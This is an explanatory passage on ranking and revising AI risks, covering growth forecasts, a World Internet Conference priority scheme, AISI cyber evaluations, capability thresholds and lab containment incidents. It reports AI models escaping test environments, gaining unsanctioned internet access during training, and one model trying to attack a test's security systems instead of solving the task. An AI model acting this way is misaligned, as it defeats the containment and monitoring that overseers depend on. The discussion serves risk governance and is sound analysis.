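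The eighth year may be too late to start work. A safeguard that takes three years to build and is needed by then must be started in the fifth year, when B's annual chance is 0.16 per cent and A still looks six times as dangerous. Early action can be very effective against a growing risk. Delaying B's growth by one year would cut its ten-year total from 9.9 to about 5 per cent. A safeguard against A would have to halve the chance in each of the ten years to achieve as much.

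A long period also has a weakness, because the result depends on a forecast of growth. B's ten-year total would be only about 1.1 per cent if B grew by 50 per cent a year instead of doubling, or if it doubled until the fifth year and then stayed level. B also cannot keep doubling indefinitely, because its probability would pass 100 per cent in the fifteenth year. An analyst should therefore state a risk's present level and its assumed growth separately, and rank the risks over both a short and a long period.

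### The World Internet Conference's scheme

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference proposed a scheme for setting and revising priorities. It sorts particular situations, not whole categories of risk, by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how much time people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

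| | Limited consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| High urgency | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Assess before release and keep the means to intervene |
| Low urgency | Manage routinely and review periodically | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

In a rapid response, platforms and institutions share reports, warn people who may be affected and help victims. Long-term monitoring tracks the effects on different occupations and groups, so that governments can adjust training and teaching. Assessment before release includes tests for dangerous abilities, and developers may have to restrict or postpone a system. They also need to be able to take control of it, return it to an earlier version or shut it down. Routine management relies on quality checks, human review and user feedback.

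Impersonation fraud clearly needs a rapid response, and the loss of entry-level work needs long-term monitoring. Biological attack and loss of control are harder to place. Neither causes frequent harm now, so someone who gave most weight to existing harm would rate them as less urgent and only monitor them. It is safer to follow the World Internet Conference's summary, which recommends assessment before release wherever harm may be widespread and hard to reverse, whether or not it is urgent.

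The World Internet Conference also assessed five areas of risk:

| Area | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents and rapid growth, with strong evidence on fraud and cyberattacks | Substantial harm already |
| False information | Fake content keeps spreading, and detection is unreliable | Substantial harm, reaching more people |
| Critical systems, such as power and health care | More high-risk uses, with a rising danger of failure and overreliance | Growing harm, with possibly significant effects |
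| Society and human thinking | Changes in jobs and education are still emerging | Limited now, but accumulating |
| Catastrophic and existential risks | Mainly capability tests and expert judgement | Harm starting to appear, with severe potential consequences |

It considers the first three areas the most pressing now. For the fourth, it cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students. An AI tutor that could give them answers improved their practice results, but after they lost access to it, they scored about 17 per cent lower in examinations than students who had never used AI.

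The scheme has no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences. This avoids false precision, but two governments could choose different responses to the same evidence, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Some of the triggers for reassessing a routine risk are at least observable: a large expansion of use, entry into settings where mistakes matter more, or a cluster of similar incidents. The scheme requires regular reviews but sets no interval for them.

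### How AI cyber risk moved in 2025 and 2026

Cyberattacks are the clearest case of an AI risk that changed quickly. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them.

Those exercises test separate skills, so AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

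In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Over two years, tasks would become 8 times as long at the first rate and about 34 times as long at the second. AISI stresses that these trends describe past progress and are not predictions.

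These results show capability rather than harm, because the simulated networks were undefended and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that releasing GPT-5.5 didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the longer term, since the models had been out for a short time and developers had added safeguards against misuse.

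OpenAI's own ratings rose over the same period. It rates a model "High" if the model can develop working remote attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI had been planning as though each new model might reach this level, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave its Astra model this rating on 1 September, about seven months after the first "High" model.

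OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, between those two ratings. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which badly configured test environments had let its models reach outside systems. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI faced two separate changes at once. Astra was a more capable model, and the attack was new evidence about how well the company contained the models it already had.

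### Which priorities changed

The biggest change was that OpenAI began to treat training and testing models as a danger comparable to releasing them. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest. After the incident, it paused some training for two weeks and extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It gave safety research priority as it moved projects to more secure systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

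These measures did not prevent another failure. On 20 September a model in training gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November OpenAI said that it now trained its most advanced models without live internet access, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development. It had also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

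Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Most of the first group came from teams that train and run its models, so the extra effort doesn't seem to have reduced other work on harm.

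Other priorities stayed the same. OpenAI still released Astra, though with limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities, and both companies still intend to build more capable models. None of these measures deals with job losses, discrimination or ordinary fraud. That is reasonable in that the incidents provided no new evidence about those harms, but it also means that risks neglected before July got no more attention from the year's largest change in priorities.

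### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer will take stated measures before going further. To be useful, the promise has to specify the capability, the test for it, the measures, the deadline and who decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

Such a commitment lets a developer postpone an expensive safeguard without having to argue about it again when the danger appears. It also gives the developer's staff and critics something definite to check.

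The standard of proof matters as much as the threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra, but it still began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. If it had waited for firm evidence, it would have started 25 days later.

The threshold must also leave enough time to build the safeguard. Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete cyber tasks that take an expert 24 hours, and the safeguard takes 12 months to build. If the length of task they can complete doubles every 8 months, work has to start when models reach about 8.5 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, work has to start at about 4.1 hours. If the faster rate is correct, a developer who trusted the slower one would start at 8.5 hours, have about seven months left and finish about five months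 late. Testing only once every three months could add up to three months to the delay.

In late November 2026 both companies proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to keep superintelligence under human control.

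OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This has serious drawbacks, some of which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. A model could become much more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold, which is presumably why OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests.

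Amodei wants the law to enforce thresholds. Under his proposal, authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which gives researchers time to study the new model. Fourteen days may be too short, because OpenAI took 25 days to reach a firm conclusion about Astra.

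Critics object that conditional limits don't go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes US congressman Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first. They disagree partly about whether adequate safeguards are possible. An if-then commitment makes sense if they are, but otherwise the only honest promise is to stop at the threshold.

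### When to review a risk, and when to move it down

Thresholds only work if somebody checks them, and how often they need checking depends on how fast the risk is changing. If an ability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold between annual reviews but only about 1.6-fold between quarterly ones. A risk that changes slowly, such as the loss of entry-level work, may need a review only when new employment figures come out.

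Some events should prompt a review before the next scheduled one, such as the release of a new model, the publication of a model's weights, access to new tools, or use in hospitals or power grids. Abilities can also jump between releases, as AISI's results for the newer version of Mythos Preview show. Amodei proposes compulsory risk assessments when developers start to train an advanced model, when they start to use it internally, and before they release it.

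Reviews should be able to lower a risk's priority as well as raise it. Otherwise the list of urgent risks will only grow, until the label means nothing. The World Internet Conference accepts that better safeguards may return some risks to routine management. Good reasons for moving a risk down include:

- independent testers repeatedly fail to defeat the safeguards on current models;
- recorded harm falls while use and reporting stay the same or rise;
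- people gain more time to intervene, for example because firms repair flaws faster;
- research shows that a necessary step in the argument for the risk is false.

A year without incidents is not enough by itself to lower a risk's priority, and neither are good results from a developer's own tests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share Astra did not refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. But Astra is also more capable, so each request that succeeds could do more harm. If each did five times as much harm, that would roughly cancel the improvement in refusals.

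OpenAI also gave both models chances to attack the security systems around a test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but less than three weeks after OpenAI published it, another of the company's models got past network restrictions during training.

As Morgenstern warned about water pollution, an agency that moves a risk down the order shouldn't remove the safeguards that keep that risk low. It can stop adding effort, keep the existing controls and set a date to check that the risk has stayed low.

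### How these methods fail

Tests can become too easy to measure what models can do. The longest task in AISI's set would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. These tests couldn't distinguish a model with a 20-hour limit from one with a 200-hour limit, so a threshold anywhere in that range would be useless. AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

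OpenAI had a similar problem when Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of its ability to exploit known flaws. The company was also concerned that Astra's training data might have included the test material, so it made a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Developers could reduce such delays by preparing the next test before models master the current one, and by treating a nearly perfect score as a reason to assume the model has passed the threshold.

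Developers may also rewrite a threshold as they approach it. Constantin linked OpenAI's promised revision of its framework to Astra nearing the critical level (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The timing looks bad, but OpenAI still applied the old threshold to Astra, and the growing risk from internal testing was a good reason for new rules.

The danger is greater when a change weakens the rules. OpenAI's November proposal would let the limits rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. This is sensible if outsiders confirm the improvement, but a limit doesn't constrain a company that can raise it whenever it gets close. One protection is to keep the old threshold for any model already in training and apply the new one only to later models. Another is to require an outside body to approve any change that loosens a threshold.

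Finally, priorities can follow the latest incident. Suppose two risks are equally large, and each has a 30 per cent chance every year of causing an incident that makes the news. In 42 per cent of years, exactly one of them will cause such an incident. A government that gave extra money to whichever risk was in the news would keep changing its budget even though neither risk had changed.

It would be wrong to ignore incidents, since a surprising one can be strong evidence. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer's containment is weak. If it is weak, they expect models to escape in half of all years, and if it is strong, in one year in 20. After a year with an escape, they should raise the chance that containment is weak from 10 to about 53 per cent. By contrast, one more voice-cloning fraud should hardly change their estimates, because such frauds happen every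 day.

The July incidents were surprising enough to justify more work on containment. According to InfoCom, Anthropic says it delayed its next model for reasons unrelated to any security incident. If so, that is a better sign of planning than a delay forced by an incident. Governments can also reserve part of the budget for risks that seldom produce incidents, such as an AI-aided epidemic, to protect work that is less visible.
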